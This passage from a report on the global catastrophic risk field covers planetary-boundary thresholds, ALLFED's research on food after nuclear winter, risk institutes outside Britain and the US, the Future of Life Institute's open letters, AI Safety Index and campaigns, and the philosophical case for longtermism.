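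One group studied "planetary boundaries". The Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues had proposed in 2009 that the Earth has thresholds beyond which it might change abruptly, for example by losing its ice sheets. Since nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies, they recommended stopping at a boundary well short of it. For carbon dioxide they chose 350 parts per million. But Baum (2014) points out in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* that there is only a probability, not a guarantee, that 350 is safe.

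The other group, to which Baum belonged, worked with probabilities but was vague about what counted as a catastrophe. Baum and Handoh combined the first group's threshold with the second group's use of probability. They proposed that society should first decide what chance of crossing a threshold it will accept, and then work out the boundary from that.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold for losing an ice sheet is equally likely to lie anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The probability that a concentration of *x* has crossed it is then:

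*p* = (*x* − 350) / 200

A society that accepts a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold must stop at 360 parts per million, or at 352 if it accepts only 1 percent. At 420, which the atmosphere has already passed, the probability is 35 percent. The calculation replaces a vague instruction to keep a safe distance with a choice that people can debate. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of where the threshold might be, which for most of the Earth's systems is largely expert judgement.

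Baum and Handoh then applied the same idea to people. They supposed that human civilisation also has a threshold, beyond which it would move into "a completely different state", perhaps with a far smaller population or none. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that crosses this threshold. This avoids choosing a round number of deaths, such as 10 million or 10 percent of humanity, but applying the definition requires knowing how much damage civilisation can take and still recover, which nobody knows.

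Baum and Handoh's example of phosphorus shows why it is still useful to separate the two thresholds. Farmers spread phosphorus on fields as fertiliser, and much of it washes into rivers and the sea. There it feeds algae, which use up the oxygen that fish need when they decay. In the worst case, large parts of the ocean would lose their oxygen and most sea life would die. This would cross an environmental threshold, but people might manage without seafood, and it probably can't happen for thousands of years. Phosphorus would rank near the top of a list of planetary dangers, but in Baum and Handoh's scheme it is a grave threat to nature and an uncertain one to civilisation.

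In a 2024 paper, Baum used the human threshold to argue that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk. He held that other researchers had defined global catastrophe too narrowly, and that our uncertainty about the effects of warming is itself a reason to include it. This argument has some merit, because a danger that scientists haven't ruled out is still a risk. But it needs some minimum probability, or every badly understood danger would qualify. Beard and Torres call the 2014 framework important but underdeveloped and only informally applied.

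Four years later the Cambridge researchers produced their fuller scheme, in which even an asteroid impact becomes a global catastrophe only if several other things go wrong. Shahar Avin's team included a philosopher, two biologists who work on ecology and conservation, a geneticist, a specialist in disaster law, and Rees. They sorted the systems that people need to survive into seven levels, from physical conditions such as a tolerable temperature up to food supplies and healthcare. Each level depends on those below it. Failures can spread through the air, through networks that people have built, or through things that copy themselves, among which Avin and colleagues counted viruses, computer malware and harmful ideas.

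At the University of Copenhagen, the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas borrowed the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure from disaster research. A hazard is what strikes, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes people likely to succumb, and exposure is the contact between the two. When a giant volcano erupts, the hazard is the eruption, the vulnerability is farming that can't cope with poor light, and the exposure is the worldwide dimming of the sun. They warned that civilisation might also end in a "boring apocalypse", without any spectacular hazard, and that preventing a pandemic or nuclear war would achieve little if social strife or the collapse of ecosystems destroyed us decades later.

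In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite research on mass extinctions as some evidence for this. The research suggests that an asteroid or massive volcanic activity could cause a mass extinction only after living communities had lost some of their resilience. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh still wanted the field to study sudden disasters, and argued that it had room for both.

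Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole applied this approach to volcanoes. They compared the positions of active volcanoes with those of shipping lanes, undersea cables, air routes and factories, and found seven places where many of these lie close together. One is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips and has volcanoes on the edge of its capital. Earlier researchers had mostly worried about the largest eruptions. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), a collection of the centre's work, uses the study to illustrate how a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do harm worldwide.

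Two eruptions in recent decades support the claim that location matters. In 2010 Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland grounded flights across Europe and cost the world economy about 5 billion dollars. Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in 1991 with around a hundred times the force but did less than a fifth as much economic damage. The claim that such an eruption could be a global catastrophe is much weaker. The lowest threshold in use for a global catastrophe, from Bostrom and Ćirković's book, is 10 trillion dollars of losses, 2,000 times the cost of Eyjafjallajökull. An eruption that stopped chip production for years would cost far more than a week without flights, but it would have to set off other failures to come close to ending civilisation.

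This is a general difficulty with the systems approach, because it is much easier to show that a weakness exists than to estimate how likely it is to end in disaster. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods for estimating such probabilities and found no perfect one, and Baum replied that the best methods are also the hardest to use. Cambridge researchers have built tools to improve the evidence, such as a dataset on how long past states lasted and a program that helps to sort through the literature. People often ask Beard and Hobson which risk to worry about most. They think the demand for a ranking is a mistake, and compare it to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew exactly which disaster was coming. They would rather make humanity more resilient to disasters that nobody has predicted, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which weakness to repair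 first.

### Food without sunlight

ALLFED studies how to feed people if nuclear war, a large asteroid impact or a giant volcanic eruption blocked the sunlight that crops need. David Denkenberger, an American mechanical engineer, became interested in the problem after reading that fungi might thrive if humans died out in such a disaster. He wondered why people couldn't survive by eating the fungi.

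He and another engineer, Joshua Pearce, published a book on the idea, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, in 2014. Storing several years of food for the whole world would be extremely expensive and would raise food prices for the poor while the stores filled up. Denkenberger and Pearce therefore looked for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, and bacteria that feed on natural gas. Baum wrote some of the early papers with them. Denkenberger founded ALLFED in 2017 to continue the work. Its researchers are spread over several countries. Like GCRI, it uses a fiscal sponsor instead of having its own charitable status.

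Its engineers ask how quickly people could produce enough of each food, and at what cost. In 2024 a team led by Florian Jehn published a model of seaweed farming after a nuclear war. The team used climate models' predictions of light, temperature and nutrients in each part of the ocean to calculate how fast one edible species would grow there. In the model, it grew well in the tropics, and better after a larger war, because the cooled surface water sinks and brings up nutrients from below. Starting with a small stock, farmers could increase production within about 9 to 14 months to the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's present demand for food. People could eat only part of this because seaweed contains a lot of iodine. The rest would replace animal feed and crops now used to make fuel.

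The main limit in the model is how fast people can build the seaweed farms, which need huge amounts of rope. The biology looks promising, but the result assumes that factories, ships and trade still work after a war that has burned many of the world's cities. ALLFED's researchers know this, and some study how to farm if electricity and industry fail. Their best argument is that planning is cheap compared with the possible loss. A government that knew in advance where to grow seaweed would waste less of the few months before existing food stocks ran out.

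ALLFED has relied heavily on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. In April 2025 it publicly asked for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its programmes. It was still working with the Cambridge centre that year, when Jehn and colleagues published their survey of the field with co-authors from the centre.

### Outside Britain and the United States

Outside Britain and the United States, the oldest of the larger organisations is the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who made a fortune on the Swedish stock market by calculating risks, founded it in 2012 with his own money. He believed that the main problem was the way countries make decisions together. In 2016 the foundation announced a competition with 5 million dollars in prize money for a better system of global governance. Thousands of people sent proposals,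 but no government has adopted one.

Szombatfalvy died in 2022, but the Global Challenges Foundation still publishes a regular survey. The latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), covers climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. It considers AI only in this military role, whereas most lists from Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area would put a superintelligence that escapes human control first. The contributors, who include Rockström, all conclude that the world needs better global governance, as Szombatfalvy believed when he set up the foundation.

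Two universities took the subject in other directions. Kyoto University opened a graduate school of "human survivability" in 2013 to train future leaders in several disciplines. In 2021 Heidelberg University opened a Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies with money from Germany's federal research ministry. Its scholars, mostly from history, literature, archaeology and the social sciences, study how people have imagined the end of the world and how communities lived on after their own world ended, as many did in the Americas after the Spanish conquest. They don't estimate probabilities and mostly don't see preventing extinction as their job.

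Other groups are much closer to the Anglo-American field. Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands in 2021. He shares the fear of uncontrolled AI that is common in the Bay Area, but he thinks experts have spent too long talking to one another, so his group writes newspaper articles, holds public debates and tests whether reading about the danger changes people's minds. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva the same year. It began with a broad focus on how international organisations handle long-term risks and now concentrates on AI at the United Nations, where many smaller countries have few diplomats who can follow the subject. The institute depends on philanthropic grants.

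Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works in Spanish and has members in Spain and Latin America. In 2023 it joined ALLFED to draw up a plan for feeding Argentina after a nuclear winter or a huge volcanic eruption. Argentina is a sensible place to start because it grows far more food than its people eat and lies in the southern hemisphere, where most climate models predict milder cooling after a northern war. A plan might make its government less likely to panic and ban exports that people in other countries would depend on. The group has also worked on AI regulation, so its interests overlap with those of its English-speaking counterparts, but it chooses problems its members' governments could act on.

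In Beijing, Brian Tse's Concordia AI advises companies and policymakers on the safety of advanced AI and publishes reports in English on Chinese research on the subject. Concordia calls itself a social enterprise and says it takes no government money. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of the most powerful models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state support. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads other groups in Beijing that work on the long-term risks of AI. Researchers in these organisations worry about many of the same dangers as those in California, but they have better access to Chinese laboratories and officials and less freedom to criticise them.

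The lawyer Cecil Abungu founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi to train African researchers in AI governance and safety. Its researchers have asked what happens to countries that will live with advanced AI but have hardly any say in how companies build it. This adds a question about power to a subject that Bay Area researchers often treat as technical.

The work in New Zealand most clearly reflects where the researchers live. Matt Boyd, an independent researcher, and Nick Wilson, a public-health professor at the University of Otago, asked which island countries could best preserve a population through an extreme pandemic. They scored 20 countries on features such as population, isolation, food and energy supplies, and political stability. Australia came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. The paper appeared in late 2019, a few months before Australia and New Zealand closed their borders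 against Covid-19 and largely kept it out.

Baum and the Australian researcher Vanessa Adams later looked for places that had worked as refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. They chose Western Australia, which has a land border with the rest of the country, and China, which has more than a billion people and land borders with 14 countries. A refuge evidently doesn't have to be an island if its government can control who enters. Neither place stayed closed permanently, and the virus spread in both in 2022. Western Australia had used the time to vaccinate nearly all its adults, whereas many of China's oldest people still lacked full protection when restrictions ended.

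Boyd and Wilson then compared how 38 island countries would fare in a nuclear winter. Australia and New Zealand did well again because they produce several times as much food as they need. But New Zealand's farmers run their machines on imported fuel, and the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so it could grow plenty of food and still fail to harvest or deliver it. Someone listing the hazards that threaten New Zealand could easily overlook this one, because it could happen without a bomb falling anywhere near the country.

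These groups do not follow Oxford or the Bay Area on everything, and those with their own money differ most. Szombatfalvy's foundation and the German state could fund work that no effective altruist donor was likely to choose. Most groups that depend on the field's usual donors have moved towards AI. Donors may have caused this, but AI also became much more important during those years, and people who already worried about it were the most likely to found such groups.

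### University, non-profit or policy institute?

Founders have had to choose a legal home for their work, and each choice has cost them something.

| Form | Examples | Freedom | Security of funding | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University centre | CSER, Future of Humanity Institute | Wide choice of subjects, but the university controls hiring and grants | Can attract foundations and state funders, mostly for a few years at a time | A famous name, students, and access to officials |
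| Independent non-profit | GCRI, ALLFED | No faculty to satisfy, but donors may pay for only part of the agenda | Weak, since losing one donor or colleague can threaten everything | Depends on the reputation of a few people |
| Policy institute | Simon Institute, Concordia AI | Must stay useful and acceptable to governments | Grants and sometimes fees, both sensitive to political fashion | Direct contact with decision-makers, though its effects are hard to prove |

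Researchers at a university can say unwelcome things and still have an audience, which is probably why the staff in Oxford were so reluctant to leave. Cambridge's centre, unlike Oxford's, has so far stayed open. Its interdisciplinary home and slower growth may have helped, but two centres are too few to tell.

Because GCRI was independent, no dean could close it and no faculty could stop Baum from publishing on anthrax. He could keep it going even when he was its only core member. But that survival is worth less if the institute can no longer do the work it was founded for, and Baum could not make donors pay for an assessment of every risk at once.

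The staff of a policy institute are more likely to be present when officials draft a rule, but they also have the strongest reason to avoid proposals that would get them excluded from later meetings. Szombatfalvy avoided most of these constraints by funding his foundation himself, which very few researchers can do.

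## How did the Future of Life Institute move from conferences to campaigns?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in 2014 as a group of volunteers who organised discussions among scientists. By 2026 it was buying television advertisements in five American states to demand laws on AI.

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the Future of Life Institute with Jaan Tallinn and two doctoral students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark had previously worked with Bostrom on planet-destroying disasters. The founders launched the institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* names the geneticist George Church and Frank Wilczek among the speakers at the launch. At first the founders worried about new technologies in general, but their next event was about AI alone.

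### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a conference in San Juan on the first weekend of 2015. Until then, warnings about superintelligence had come mostly from people outside the AI profession, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who both attended. Some of the people building AI helped write the San Juan programme. The organising committee included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

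The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the conference programme. The sessions covered jobs, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, and the law on self-driving cars and other autonomous machines. In a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk discussed whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that people lost control of it. The organisers left the early afternoons free for talks on the beach.

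The organizers admitted no journalists, and nobody could publish another person's remarks without permission. They wanted candid discussion, and a Google researcher who speculated about human extinction in front of reporters could expect an embarrassing headline. The drawback is that outsiders can't check who changed their minds.

The organisers also circulated an open letter, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and came with a list of research topics. It did not call for stopping or delaying any work, so company researchers could sign without criticising their employers.

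On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as agreeing with the "leading AI researchers" who had signed. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money was for technical work and the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy.

Nearly 300 teams applied to FLI's open competition, and outside experts reviewed their proposals. In July, 37 of the teams received about $7 million in total, according to Fortune (2015). Open Philanthropy contributed part of the money. One grant of $136,000 paid for a study of how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that the largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. The Cambridge centre had helped to pay for the conference and had Musk as an adviser, so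 donors, organisers and recipients overlapped even though outsiders judged the applications.

This is still FLI's clearest success. It called for research on AI safety and was funding some within six months. It is harder to say how much the conference did to make the subject respectable. Nate Soares of MIRI called it a turning point, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the summer before and had already impressed Musk. The meeting did not slow the industry down. In December 2015 Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who had both been in San Juan, helped found OpenAI.

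### Asilomar and the killer drones

In January 2017 FLI brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. CSER (2017) reported that the Cambridge centre's three founders spoke or sat on panels. Participants discussed a draft list of principles in small groups and then voted, and FLI kept only the principles that at least 90 percent supported.

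Twenty-three principles passed. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI systems able to improve themselves repeatedly must be under strict control. The 90 percent rule gave the list authority but favoured wording that rivals could accept without changing their plans. Nobody had to decide what strict control meant or who would enforce it. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

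FLI made a more definite demand in July 2015, when it published a letter, signed by thousands of AI and robotics researchers, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The signatories argued that such weapons would need no rare materials and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Bill Joy had made a similar argument about other technologies.

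Two years later Russell and FLI made *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes. In it, a salesman shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries enough explosive to pierce a skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017, and millions of people watched it online.

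Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, objected that governments were already developing defences against small drones and had little reason to mass-produce a weapon for killing civilians. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied that the defences were far from ready, and that manufacturers who supplied armies would eventually supply others too. Small drones have since killed many people in Ukraine, though human pilots steered most of the drones.

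In 2018 DeepMind and more than 150 other organisations signed FLI's pledge not to help make or use lethal autonomous weapons. At the end of 2025 states had still not agreed a treaty on these weapons. The UN General Assembly had passed resolutions expressing concern by large majorities, but these owe at least as much to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that predates FLI, as to FLI itself. FLI's distinct contribution was to recruit AI researchers to the cause.

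### The pause letter of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later and became public the following week. It called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". The letter said governments should impose the pause if the companies could not arrange it quickly.

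Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. A few days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that FLI did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

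The demand was hard to apply in practice because the signatories did not define "more powerful". A developer knows before training how much computing power a model will need, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so its competitors could not have known exactly where a limit based on computing power lay.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, and the total later passed 31,000. They included Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms that Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed.

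Some of the early signatures were false because people could at first add a name without proving it was theirs. Someone entered Xi Jinping. The list also included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter. FLI removed the false names and held back new ones until it could check them. The mistake gave hostile journalists an easy story in the week when most people first heard of the letter, though it had no bearing on whether a pause was wise.

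Researchers who study the present harms of AI made a more serious objection. The first work FLI cited as evidence of "profound risks" was a 2021 paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter, writing that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's writing and pictures without consent, and concentrating power in a few hands.

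Tegmark replied that citing a paper for one claim does not imply that its authors support the rest of the letter. That is a fair rule of citation, and the letter's requests for watermarks and liability did concern present harms. But the pause itself would have left every existing product on sale, so it would have done little about the problems the four had listed.

AI developers objected for other reasons. Altman agreed that more caution was needed but said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, thought that only governments could enforce a halt and that they should not stop a technology they did not understand. LeCun compared the idea to the Catholic Church suspending the printing press. Many people added that China would use the pause to catch up. Tegmark called the competition a "suicide race", in which everyone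 would lose if the winner lost control of its system. FLI had asked for all the main competitors to pause, but six months was hardly long enough to negotiate that with China.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

### The following six months

No major developer announced a pause. In May 2023 Google released a new model, PaLM 2, and said that it was training another, Gemini. When it presented Gemini in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests, so at least one company had spent the period doing what the signatories had asked everyone to stop. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk launched xAI, an AI company he had registered about two weeks before the date on the letter he signed.

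OpenAI came closest to complying, apparently by coincidence. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as a correction to an early draft of the letter, which had said OpenAI was training it.

Politicians responded more than companies did. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the European Union's AI law published a letter that cited FLI's. They called some of FLI's statements alarmist but shared its main concern, and they asked for a world summit on AI. The British government announced a summit in June and held it in November, but that decision is harder to trace to FLI's letter, because by then ministers had also seen the success of ChatGPT and a one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman and other company heads had signed. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that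 they would let outsiders test their systems before release. This resembled part of what FLI wanted, but it was voluntary and did not delay AI development.

That September, Tegmark told the *Guardian* he had never expected the companies to stop, and had wanted to make it acceptable to voice fears about AI in public. The letter probably did help with that, though it was a convenient aim to state after the main demand had failed.

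### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 FLI published a much shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* gives FLI's definition of superintelligence as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

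The ban was a more radical demand than the pause because it might never end, but it was easier to support. Superintelligence did not exist, so nobody had to name a model or a training run that must stop. The wording also did not specify how close to superintelligence a company could get.

Space Daily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 people had signed at the launch, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. FLI later counted 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the one-sentence warning, called the signatories the broadest group ever to endorse an open letter on AI safety.

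In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban in Britain, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti presents the 2025 statement and these bills as parts of one growing movement, but he does not show that the statement led to the bills. He runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such laws. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence differently from FLI, as a system that "could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. FLI may have made a ban easier to propose, but ControlAI's direct lobbying is at least as likely an explanation for the bills.

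### Grading the companies

FLI had meanwhile begun to publish school-style grades for AI companies, hoping to embarrass them into behaving better. The first *AI Safety Index* appeared in late 2024 and covered six companies. For the fourth *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence, and FLI averaged the results on a scale from 0 to 4.

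| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

The 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the numerical scores for 2026 come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Small changes in score between editions mean little, because some of the reviewers changed. In 2026, no company got better than a C− for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

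Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers, including Russell, are known for their concern about advanced AI. A panel of sceptics would surely have graded that area differently. The French company Mistral complained that the method penalises firms that let customers download and adapt their models. Offering models this way could explain why Mistral has fewer controls on use, but not why it had published no safety framework.

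Tegmark told Axios that the Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and cited the growing number of companies that answered FLI's questionnaire. But participation had stopped growing. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, and Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight had answered the previous December. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. The Index makes such changes easier to see, but so far there is little public evidence that it prevents them.

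### Advertisements and alliances

By 2026 FLI was trying to reach voters. It had far more money than in its early years, mainly because the programmer Vitalik Buterin had given it a huge amount of cryptocurrency. In January it brought about 90 political, religious and union leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. It again kept the press out, and The Verge Today reported that guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. In March FLI published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They wanted labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

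In February FLI had also launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reported that the campaign would cost up to $8 million and start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million. After the midterm elections in November, FLI declared that the "pro-human movement" was winning. It would be very hard to trace any Senate result to these advertisements, because candidates and their allies spend far more.

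FLI achieved a smaller but more definite result in Florida. It says that in March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis told state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work has little to do with human extinction. Unions, churches and governors care about jobs and children, so FLI has had to campaign on those subjects to win their support.

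The institute still works with researchers too. In May 2026 it finished an 18-month project on how AI affects other global risks. Its partner was the Federation of American Scientists, the lobby that Manhattan Project scientists set up in 1945.

FLI's relations with AI companies had become much worse. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic was due to list its shares, Tegmark and Aguirre joined at least 80 people in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and concluded that the company "is not a safe AI company". FLI's own reviewers had ranked Anthropic first for safety in July but gave it only a C+, and their finding about weakened promises supports one of the accusations. Some signatories, including the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, are well known for opposing efforts to slow AI down, so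 they presumably had other reasons to dislike the company.

The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment. The company has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among those building it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre asked Anthropic to stop its work on self-improving AI at once and press for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

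## How did effective altruism and longtermism enlarge the field?

Many people who later worked on existential risk came to it through a movement that began with charity for the world's poor. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that we have as strong a duty to help someone 10,000 miles away as someone drowning in front of us. Toby Ord took this seriously and decided to live on about £20,000 a year and give away the rest. Other people asked how they could do something similar, so in 2009 he and William MacAskill, then a graduate student, founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It started with 23 members, and by 2025 roughly 10,000 people had taken the pledge.

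Ord had noticed that some health programmes in poor countries did many times more good per pound than others. Sandberg recounts that Ord calculated a careless choice could easily waste 99 percent of the possible benefit. Members who compared charities this way soon began to compare whole causes. Some concluded that factory-farmed animals needed help more urgently than people did. Others reasoned that if most people who will ever live have not been born yet, protecting the future would help the most people.

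Nick Beckstead defended this view in his 2013 doctoral thesis. He considered preventing particular disasters as well as "broad" ways to improve humanity's prospects, such as better education and political systems. Beard and Torres credit him with coining the name "longtermism", though Ord and MacAskill seem to have coined it around 2017. In an article he co-wrote with Beckstead in 2013, Singer argued that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all future generations.

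### The longtermist argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, set out the most careful version of the argument. They claim that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those that do the most for the far future, meaning everything after about a century from now. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives. If we instead discounted well-being by 1 percent a year, a life in a thousand years would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and the argument would fail.
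2. The expected number of future people is enormous. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, which relies on some chance that people settle space or create conscious computers. Their most cautious estimate, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century.
3. We can predictably affect the far future. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee, but extinction is permanent. A world ruled by a superintelligence with bad goals might also last as long as civilisation does.
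4. Reducing these risks is cheap enough to beat the best ways of helping people now. For comparison, they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

They then estimate how many future lives $100 would save, or achieve something equally valuable, in three areas:

| Expected future lives | Finding asteroids | Preventing pandemics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
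| 10^24 | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10^18 | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10^14 | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

On the most cautious estimate, only AI safety spending saves more lives per dollar than bednets, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that AI has at least a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard data support these numbers. If both figures were 0.001 percent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the cautious estimate, fewer than bednets would, though Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable. Still, for a reader who doubts that people will ever settle space, their argument depends on a guess about AI.

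Greaves and MacAskill also consider a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have supported spreading Christianity by force because nobody then understood how much science would matter. We may be just as ignorant about what will matter. They reply that people can only act on the information they have, and that a society in doubt could pay for more research or save its money for later. This is a sensible defence of trying to help the far future, but it gives us little reason to expect that our efforts will look wiser than the medieval longtermist's.

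### Claims of people who already exist

People who share Narveson's view see no loss in happy lives that never begin. Greaves and MacAskill again use AI to answer them. A huge population might exist whether or not a superintelligence or a dictator controlled the future, and AI safety work would affect how well those people lived. Someone can care about their welfare without thinking it good to create more people.

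In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen questions whether this creates a duty. Large changes in history change who meets whom and which children are born. Someone born under the dictatorship probably would not have existed in the freer world, so it is hard to say we made that person worse off by failing to prevent it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still feel the dictatorship is worse, but it is less clear that we must make large sacrifices to prevent it when no particular person could complain if we didn't.

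Greaves and MacAskill also need a principle connecting what would be best to what we ought to do. They argue that when the stakes are high enough, we should choose the best option, even if we would normally be free to favour our own projects or the people close to us. Mogensen rejects this principle. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge From Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, also identifies it as the source of longtermism's conflict with some moral views, on which no number of weak claims can outweigh a strong one. A child who will die without a bednet has a strong claim to help, while any one future person has only a weak claim, because a donation barely changes that person's prospects. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against such views instead of trying to accommodate them.

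Singer became more cautious too. In 2021 he warned that present problems can seem almost trivial when people judge them only by how much they threaten human survival.

### Tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a $1,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 100 billion. Bostrom had earlier calculated that far smaller reductions could be worth more than a billion lives if there is a chance that the future will be large enough.

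Critics see this as a reason to distrust expected value. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create an astronomical amount of happiness in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised amount is large enough, handing over the wallet still has a higher expected value than keeping it. Philosophers call accepting such gambles on principle "fanaticism".

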